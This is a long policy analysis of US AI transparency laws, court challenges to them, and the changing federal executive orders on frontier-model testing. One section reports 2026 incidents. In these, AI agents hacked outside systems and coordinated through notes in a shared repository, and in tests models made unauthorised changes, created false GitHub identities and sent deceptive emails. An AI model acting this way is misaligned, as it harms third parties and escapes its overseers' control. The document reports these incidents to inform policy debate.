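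SB 261, the climate-risk reporting law, failed entirely. It requires companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority called part of what the law required "subjective ideological assessments", and held that California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly.

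The last of those alternatives is odd from a company's point of view, because a legal limit on emissions would cost most businesses far more than writing a report every two years. But the First Amendment protects speech much more strongly than it protects business conduct, so a state can sometimes impose the more expensive rule more easily. Legislators who choose disclosure rules because they are milder may find them harder to defend in court.

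The judges did not split by the party of the president who appointed them. Jacqueline Nguyen, an Obama appointee, wrote the majority opinion, and Mark Bennett, a Trump appointee, dissented in part. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws* identifies the third judge, Kiyo Matsumoto, as a George W. Bush appointee.

The ruling covers only whether California may enforce the laws while the case continues, and the full court or the Supreme Court could still take it up. Companies had to file their first Scope 1 and 2 reports on November 10, the day after the decision. The lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, the whole law could fall, including the Scope 1 and 2 requirements.

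That has happened to another California law this year. In *Fresenius Med. Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a case about groups that help patients pay for health coverage, the Ninth Circuit held that one disclosure requirement passed the *Zauderer* test but could not be separated from the law's unconstitutional provisions. A court can therefore strike down a modest, lawful duty because legislators put it in the same bill as a more ambitious one that is unconstitutional.

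### How political controversy weakens a disclosure law

The word "uncontroversial" mattered little in these cases until 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on what crisis pregnancy centres had to tell their clients. The notices concerned abortion, which the court refused to treat as uncontroversial. Since then, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, companies have been able to argue that even a factual disclosure deserves stricter review if its subject is divisive.

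The Ninth Circuit has applied the idea well beyond abortion. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could require a company to publish its existing moderation policies, but not to describe them under politically charged headings chosen by the state. The court has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods. In those cases the controversy was scientific, over whether the substances cause cancer in people.

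Opponents of a disclosure law can therefore improve their chances in court, as well as in the legislature, by turning its subject into a party fight. The business groups fighting California's climate laws argued that both laws compelled speech on "controversial policy matters", according to *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). A decade of Republican attacks on climate policy, including the campaign against ESG, made that argument easier. No judge has said that the campaign changed the outcome, though, so that link is an inference.

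At the January 2026 hearing, a lawyer defending the laws argued that a company can report that the war in Ukraine threatens its supply chain without commenting on the war, and that climate risk is no different, according to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*. The majority evidently did not accept this argument for SB 261. It did accept something close to it for Scope 1 and 2 emissions disclosures, stressing that companies need not accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

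So controversy alone was not enough to block the emissions disclosures, even though climate change divides the parties about as deeply as any subject. Controversy mattered most where the law also required companies to give opinions. In 2019 the same court had upheld a city's warning about carrying mobile phones in a pocket, despite some scientific dispute about the radiation, because the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political argument. The cancer-warning cases are harder to fit into this pattern, and they matter for AI because experts disagree about how likely frontier models are to cause a catastrophe. Polls show broad support in both parties for regulating AI, but a company could cite the expert disagreement against a disclosure rule even if the parties never split over safety.

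### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The leading free-speech challenge to an AI transparency law is against California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it, but it need not list individual works. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation.

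Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between models. For instance, before relying on a model's medical answers, a consumer might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the ruling at length.

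xAI said California's real purpose was to expose bias in the data and so influence what its models say. Bernal pointed out that the language about bias came from a union federation that supported the bill, and appeared nowhere in the law. Leaving bias out of AB 2013 may have helped it in court, much as leaving it out had helped Idaho's 2019 law in the legislature.

Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny anyway because the Supreme Court has rarely applied the *Zauderer* test outside cases about misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, he saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win. California might have to show that high-level summaries help consumers and that requiring less disclosure would not have helped them as much.

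xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. Complying has not required much detail so far. OpenAI's summary, for example, groups the data behind all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data.

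The climate ruling came nine days before the hearing. It probably helps California, because a training-data summary, like a report of Scope 1 emissions, states facts about what the company itself did. xAI could reply that questions about who owns the data concern third parties, as Scope 3 emissions do, but a developer knows which datasets it used and doesn't have to estimate. Neither court has ruled on that comparison.

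A broad ruling for xAI could endanger laws that cover more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among them. Ben Rashkovich is a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California with almost 30 co-signatories. Rashkovich expects the courts to lean towards the state, but warns that repeated requests for injunctions could leave transparency laws going in and out of force unpredictably while models become more capable. SB 261 had been paused for a year before the court explained why.

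A federal law would face the same problem, because the First Amendment binds Congress as much as California. A bipartisan group in the House has proposed an AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on disclosing training data. Companies could challenge those rules under the First Amendment too.

Two other kinds of AI law have been challenged in court, but neither concerns transparency about how developers build or test models. xAI's suit against Colorado concerns a law on algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down California's law on deceptive AI-generated election content on First Amendment grounds. That law restricted what people could post and required labels on parody, so it burdened political speech much more directly than a requirement to publish a safety report does.

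### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. They must also regularly send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's emergency services office.

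Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety work who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

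New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act relies on New York's general labor law to protect whistleblowers.

None of the rulings described above concerned either law. The ratings in the table are therefore inferences from how courts treated similar duties. New York's federal courts are also in a different circuit and need not follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

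| Duty | Closest comparison | Likely exposure to a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Existing social media moderation policies, which the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could make public | Moderate |
| Test results for a released model | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, allowed to proceed | Low to moderate |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | SB 261's climate-risk reports, probably unconstitutional | High |
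| Incident report | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, allowed to proceed | Low to moderate |
| Whistleblower protection | Ordinary employment law | Low |

**Safety frameworks.** SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own safety approach, not to adopt the state's. Most leading developers had already promised to publish frameworks, so the extra burden is small. But the law specifies which subjects they must cover, and the legislature chose the term "catastrophic risk." A company could compare these requirements to the mandatory categories that led to the social media law's defeat in court. California's best argument is that frameworks help customers choose a supplier, which would make them commercial speech.

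A model's score on a test of hacking ability is a fact about a product, much like a factory's emissions, whereas a conclusion that the model poses a low risk of catastrophe is a prediction. SB 261 failed largely because it required predictions. SB 53 requires both kinds of statement, often in the same document.

In another, even closer case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The court objected that the requirement made businesses "opine on" harmful content. California could reply that the harm in that case came from other people's speech, which raises censorship concerns that don't arise when a developer assesses whether its model could help make a biological weapon. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also stronger than its interest in informing investors. Under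 strict scrutiny, though, a company would answer that the state could test models itself or restrict dangerous ones directly, as the court suggested for emissions. The company could also cite the reports that developers already publish voluntarily.

California would also need better evidence that publishing risk assessments makes AI safer. The requirement to report emissions survived partly because researchers had measured the effect of reporting them. The AI laws are so new that barely any comparable evidence exists.

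Incident reports describe past events involving the developer's own model, and governments have long required similar reports about data breaches and defective products. The First Amendment still applies when the reports go to an agency instead of the public. The children's risk assessments went to the state attorney general on request and were not public, yet the court applied strict scrutiny. But an agency can use an incident report to respond to a danger, which gives the state a purpose beyond informing consumers. The difficult cases will be those in which a developer has to decide whether a model's strange behaviour counts as an incident.

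**Whistleblower protection.** A ban on firing employees for reporting a danger regulates the employer's conduct and protects the employee's speech. It requires the company to say very little, apart from telling staff about their rights. The ban could therefore survive a ruling that weakened public reporting requirements, provided the court found it severable from the rest of the law. Regulators might then learn about a dangerous model from an employee even if they could no longer require the company to publish an assessment of it.

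Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The climate ruling five months later supports all of this advice. But following it makes disclosures less useful for AI safety, because the facts that are easiest to defend in court, such as test scores and past incidents, show less about future danger than a developer's honest opinion of its own model.

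## US executive orders on AI: revoked, replaced and partly restored

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so federal AI safety policy has depended on executive orders. Biden issued the main one in October 2023. Trump revoked it in January 2025, then restored one of its aims on a voluntary basis in June 2026. Federal ESG rules have not been revived in this way.

### How long executive orders last

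A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing another one, but usually doesn't. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) tracked orders year by year from 1937 to 2013 to study which ones last. The study used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to measure how long patients live after treatment. It tested whether the risk of revocation varied with an order's fixed features, such as its length and press coverage, and with political conditions, such as how far the sitting president disagreed with the one who had signed it. Disagreement between presidents raised the risk.

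*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the nearly 6,500 orders in the data. In a supplement, Lowande and Poznansky show that most of the political effects found with the original method change direction depending on which control variables a researcher includes, although the effect of disagreement between presidents holds up best. About 23% of the revocations in the original data come from a single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 to clear out more than 360 obsolete ones.

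Lowande and Poznansky found that, on average, 11% of orders were revoked by a president in the next full term after signing. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party had controlled Congress. It was 6.6 points lower for orders with effects that are hard to undo, such as those that led the government to sell land, move property or assign staff to a new purpose.

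On those figures, an order that passes to a hostile president will probably survive that president's term. But the averages include many routine administrative orders. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* points out that few orders set policy, and that the ones that do keep changing. Presidents from Carter to Obama repeatedly reversed one another on government secrecy. *Between Two Fires*, which also counts lesser changes, finds that presidents altered half of all the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group.

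The pattern may also be getting worse. *Left, Right, Left*, Laine's 2026 dissertation on 8,304 orders and presidential memoranda, finds that since 1995 presidents have increasingly used reversals to address questions of values and identity instead of practical problems. It also finds that an earlier president's reversal of a policy is one of the best predictors that a later president will reverse it too.

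Recent events support Laine. Lowande and Poznansky's examples of lasting executive action included a Clinton-era order on environmental justice, which two Republican presidents had opposed but left in place. Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year after their article appeared.

### The AI orders that Biden kept

Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term. The first, in February 2019, directed agencies to prioritize AI research and open more government data to researchers. The second, signed in December 2020 after he had lost the election, set principles for agencies' own use of AI, including that it should be safe, understandable and accountable, and required each agency to publish an inventory of its AI systems. Biden left both orders in force and built on the second.

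Neither order had become a partisan issue. They required little of companies, and few voters knew they existed. Congress also wrote the inventory requirement into law in 2022, so from then on agencies would have needed inventories even if Biden had revoked the order.

Biden's Order 14110, which the Federal Register published on November 1, 2023, had none of this protection. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal it. Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which on Lowande and Poznansky's figures should have made it slightly safer, by an average of three points, but a campaign promise matters more. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. By comparison, he revoked 11 of Barack Obama's orders after taking office in 2017.

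Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Order 14179, which told officials to find the actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. That policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). What survived therefore depended on decisions about each programme. The order also gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

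### Reports on large training runs

The most demanding part of Biden's order required companies training very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mostly biological sequences. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too.

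The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office. After Trump revoked the order, the department stopped pursuing the reporting requirement, and no federal requirement has replaced it. It was the only part of the order that put a direct legal obligation on frontier developers.

Biden's reporting duty would have been hard to protect. It has no effect unless officials keep collecting and reading the reports, so a new administration can end it by stopping. Critics also argued that Biden had stretched a law meant for wartime production. The computing threshold survived in California's SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations.

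### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute fared better, partly because it did not depend on the order Trump revoked. In that order, Biden had told NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop guidelines for testing AI, and the Commerce Department set up the institute within NIST to do the work. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. That autumn, it and its British counterpart tested models from both companies.

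In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. Congress did not, but the request fits the formal model in *Persistent unilateral action*, in which a president's action lasts if it strengthens the groups that want it and so reduces later opposition. Developers gained free expertise and some credibility from the institute's tests, while nobody gained in the same way from filing reports with the Commerce Department.

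The institute's director left in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. Lutnick said officials had been using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new mission kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It dropped the concern with wider harms to society and added assessing foreign models.

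The AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) confirmed the change. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, and to examine Chinese models for security flaws and agreement with Communist Party positions. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found much easier to hijack than American ones. Testing had become part of the competition with China, which made it easier for Republicans to support.

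CAISI kept its staff and methods through the change of party but later lost influence within the government. Trump's June 2026 order does not mention it. The order gives NIST's director only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary, and lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers.

### Agency rules on AI use, clause by clause

Biden's order also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, to set rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB issued them in March 2024 as Memorandum M-24-10. Order 14179 required OMB to revise the memorandum, and OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025.

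| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Kept, with more emphasis on promoting AI |
| AI governance board in large agencies | Required | Kept |
| Annual inventory of AI uses | Required | Kept |
| Systems under stricter rules | Two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing before use | Required, with a separate independent evaluation | Kept, with independent review as part of the impact assessment |
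| Impact assessment | Required | Kept, including effects on privacy and civil rights |
| Monitoring and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Discrimination | Assess effects on equity and fairness, and reduce unlawful discrimination | No separate duty |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting systems | No separate duty |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Kept in similar terms |
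| Opting out of AI in favour of a human | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them, with written reasons | Kept |
| Deadline for the stricter rules | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Most of the mechanisms in Biden's AI policy survived, including those that safety specialists cared about most. The parts that disappeared were mostly the language on equity and some individual rights, which Republicans had called ideological. The split resembles the one over Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial algorithms.

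The statutes behind the memoranda help explain this. Congress had required OMB in 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and in 2022 it required the inventories, so OMB could rewrite its guidance but not simply cancel it. Agencies had also spent a year appointing chief AI officers and setting up boards, and these remained useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster.

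Less of the original policy lasted than the similar texts suggest. Agencies originally had to meet the stricter rules by December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office. The new memorandum gave them another year, so systems that should already have complied had until April 2026. M-25-22 made similar revisions to M-24-18, the companion memorandum on buying AI, and Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" later added conditions to M-25-22.

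Trump also revoked and replaced Biden's other AI order, which offered federal land for AI data centres. Biden issued it in January 2025, in his last week in office, and Trump left it in place until July. Trump's replacement also offers federal land but drops Biden's clean-energy conditions. Trump's remaining AI orders of 2025 mostly promoted AI in schools, exports and scientific research, apart from the December order against state AI laws.

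### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump brought government testing back with Order 14409. The order's opening section in the Federal Register praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as being about cybersecurity and American leadership. The administration did not have to admit in either document that it was restoring testing.

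A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If the NSA's director decides it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public might get the model considerably later. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

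Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, who by then was no longer Trump's AI adviser, and other technology industry figures, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

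It is unclear how much those calls changed the order. Mitchell says the postponed version was broader, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access instead of 30. But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22, so the main concessions may have come before the public delay. Either way, a few opponents with access to the president could hold up the whole policy, a weakness of any norm that depends on one person's signature.

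### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to work out the framework's details and finished almost on time. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was ready but gave no specifics, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House discussed it with developers the next day.

The White House did not publish the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meeting or spoke to attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials asked companies to submit models close to launch, not early versions.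 Several parts of the administration share the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited use of it.

That last condition matters because companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and most earlier proposals ignored this period. If the reports are right, the framework restricts internal use more than anything in Biden's order did. But the restriction begins only when the company submits a nearly finished model, and employees may have been using it long before then.

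Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework, including the strongest Chinese models, which worry US officials most. American companies with open models worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the order renaming AI. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The same day, he brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House to sign a one-page safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed.

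The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as follows:

- controls on the models themselves
- monitoring inside the company
- independent audits
- oversight by the company's board

The "Super Intelligence" safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and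 he credited Trump for this.

Biden had used much the same instrument three years earlier, in July 2023, when he brought seven companies to the White House. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included internal and external security testing before release, protection for the files that contain a model's learned abilities, labels for AI-generated content, and research on bias and privacy. Four of the seven also signed Trump's accord.

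The two promises have the same strengths and weaknesses as tools of government. A president can get such a promise in weeks, without Congress, an agency or a court, and companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House find it hard to refuse. But no official has a duty to check the results, and a company that stops keeping its promise faces no penalty. The companies that made promises in 2023 intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trump never revoked them because there was no order to revoke. His administration stopped referring to them.

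The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. Independent audits and board oversight give particular people a continuing job, whereas many of the earlier promises were about things a company would do to a model once. Whether that makes a difference depends on who chooses the auditors and what they can see, and a one-page accord can't specify much of that.

### What survived of Biden's AI policy

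| Norm under Biden | Name | Legal form | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Gone | Gone: Trump revoked the duty, and Commerce never finished its rule | No federal reporting; California uses the same computing threshold |
| AI Safety Institute | Changed in 2025 and again in 2026 | The same office in the Commerce Department, still without its own statute | Still assesses models, with a narrower mission and less published work |
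| Rules for agencies' own AI | "High-impact" replaced two older categories | A new memorandum under older statutes | Testing and monitoring duties remain, after a year's delay; several individual rights do not |
| Government access before release | "Covered frontier models" and "trusted partners" | Voluntary agreements with the institute, then a voluntary scheme under an order | Continues, with more emphasis on hacking and rules the public cannot see |
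| Company promises at the White House | An accord replaced the 2023 commitments | None in either case | Depends on each company |

None of the norms in the table survived under its original name. The only one that was mandatory for developers disappeared, and the rest either bind the government or are voluntary for companies. This roughly matches what happened with ESG, except in the fourth row, where opponents expanded a norm after they had won. Opponents don't normally do that.

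### Why testing came back

Claude Mythos Preview was probably the main cause of the June order. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too good at breaking into computer systems for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first. Government agencies reportedly began using it while the administration was still fighting Anthropic in court.

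The order does not name Mythos, but its contents suggest a link. It deals with hacking ability and leaves out biological weapons and other dangers that Biden's order covered. It gives trusted partners early access so that they can strengthen their defences, much as Anthropic had done on its own, but adds the government as the first recipient. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs.

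Officials also had reasons to want early access that had little to do with restraint. An agency that gets a powerful hacking tool a month before everyone else does can both test it and use it. The order tells homeland security officials to help agencies, local authorities and companies such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain covered models where appropriate. A government that wants these models for its own purposes will probably keep some form of access under either party. That government might care much less about publishing safety results or delaying a release.

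The incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, became public later, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. OpenAI's case was a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI researchers later traced to early May. Agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Nolan reports that the notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up work.

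Meta then disclosed that a contractor's mistake had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access during a security test, and that the model had broken into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions included creating false identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

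The June order had already set a deadline of about August 1 when the first of these incidents was disclosed, so the incidents don't explain the order and don't convincingly explain the date of the framework. Several accounts still connect them to the return of testing, and Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, notes that officials finished the framework days after the first disclosures. The incidents may have made the framework harder to abandon or weaken.

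The incidents more clearly influenced the September accord, which Basu describes as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The incidents put safety back on the president's agenda, but he still preferred to let companies police themselves, and the accord is voluntary.

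### Whether ESG had comparable events

ESG's supporters could point to plenty of disasters. In January 2025, wildfires destroyed large parts of Los Angeles while American banks were completing their exit from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and no bank rejoined because of the fires. Insurers had already been leaving parts of California and Florida as their losses rose, which is almost exactly the kind of financial risk that ESG's founders had described in 2004. Republican officials continued to attack ESG.

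Some of the difference is in how easily people can assign responsibility. Climate change makes fires more likely, but each fire has many causes and no single company started it. Nobody could claim that a better emissions report would have saved a particular street. But when an AI agent breaks into a server, investigators can often identify the model and its developer, and sometimes read the agent's notes. A test before release could also plausibly have revealed the ability.

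Events can help opponents too. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy prices jumped and oil shares soared, so funds that had avoided oil missed the gains and critics could say that ESG had weakened the West's energy supply. Republicans blamed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 partly on "woke" priorities, although rising interest rates and a run by depositors explain it much better. An AI incident could similarly help opponents of safety testing. If a Chinese model carried out a major attack, they might argue that American developers needed to move faster.

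The closest match is a corporate governance law that predates the term ESG. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, with only three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. It made executives personally certify their companies' accounts and created a new regulator for auditors. Both the rule and the regulator survive, although business groups have complained about the cost ever since. The frauds had identifiable culprits and victims, and Congress acted soon after they were exposed.

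The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico, had a less lasting effect. The Obama administration tightened rules on offshore wells in 2016, and the first Trump administration loosened them in 2019. A disaster can create the will to regulate for a few years, but the other party can undo the resulting agency rules when it takes power. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far produced nothing stronger than a voluntary framework and a one-page accord, so they may leave even less behind if a quiet year follows.

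### How weak the restored version is

Biden's order required companies to report, while participation under Trump's is voluntary. The benchmark that determines which models Trump's order covers is classified, so when a powerful new model is released, outsiders can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or the model fell below the threshold. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was public, though it was a crude measure of danger.

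The benchmark also measures only hacking ability. Biden's order addressed cyberattacks, but also models that could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or evade human control through deception. The summer's incidents most resembled loss of control, because agents used their hacking skills on targets that nobody had approved. A test of how well a model can break into a system might not show whether it will do so without permission, though the unpublished framework may go further than the order requires.

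The NSA's role raises another difficulty. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that one official should not both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no outsider can catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that gives a company early access to very valuable technology. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres carry out independent assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. The centres already work with the defence agencies and do not depend on AI developers for money. These changes would take extra time and money but would not require new legislation.

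Criticism has come from both parties' allies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, objected that a safety rulebook doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, so that the public can question its decisions. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, thinks the scheme could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. He sees it as, in effect, a licensing system that officials negotiate in private. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) raises the more basic problem that frontier AI is exposing the limits of existing tests, whoever runs them.

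Thierer has a point about pressure. A company that sells to the government, or that remembers what happened to Anthropic in February, may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request from the NSA. Participation could therefore be high while Trump supports the scheme. But this pressure depends on who is in office, and a company that gives way to it has no legal protection if officials treat it less favourably than a rival.

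Trump's order goes further than Biden's on government testing of models. The 2023 order made companies send the government the results of their own safety tests, but officials who wanted to run tests themselves relied on the institute's separate agreements with developers. Order 14409 makes that access a presidential policy and involves agencies with classified knowledge that the institute lacked. If it is properly staffed and developers cooperate honestly, the NSA could learn more from 30 days with a model than Commerce would have learned from quarterly reports, though outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

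Trump's order may also be politically safer than Biden's. Republicans who attacked Biden's order as left-wing would find it awkward to say the same of Trump's. Democrats have mostly complained that it is too weak or too secret, so a Democratic president would be more likely to extend it than to abolish it. But Laine's finding about repeated reversals is a reason for doubt. Federal policy on frontier models has already changed direction twice since 2023, and the next president could also revoke this order with a signature.

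## Whether statutes last longer

Putting a policy into law is the usual way to keep a single signature from ending it. Laws are difficult to repeal because a minority of senators can block most bills with a filibuster, which takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome. Yet Congress cut back its largest climate law only three years after passing it, and it let a security programme with almost unanimous support expire. Whether a statute lasts depends heavily on who benefits from it and how it is written.

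### How a law can create its own defenders

Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy creates groups that later defend or attack it. Paul Pierson's article *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two ways this happens. A law distributes money and other resources, which gives people a reason to organise around it. It also teaches them what to expect from the government. Public pensions are the standard example. Retired Americans vote and lobby to keep their monthly payments, so politicians in both parties are afraid to cut them.

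Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happened to American reforms after they became law. In 1986 the two parties agreed to close many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Millions of taxpayers gained a little and never organised, while the industries that had lost tax breaks lobbied to get them back, and Congress restored tax breaks over the following years. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, lasted much better. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their routes and fleets around competition, so returning to the old system would have been very expensive for them.

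Jacob Hacker and Pierson point out in *Policy Feedback in an Age of Polarization* (2019) that the theory assumes politicians fear the people who benefit from a programme. Politicians who fear their party's donors and primary voters more may vote against a programme that helps their own district.

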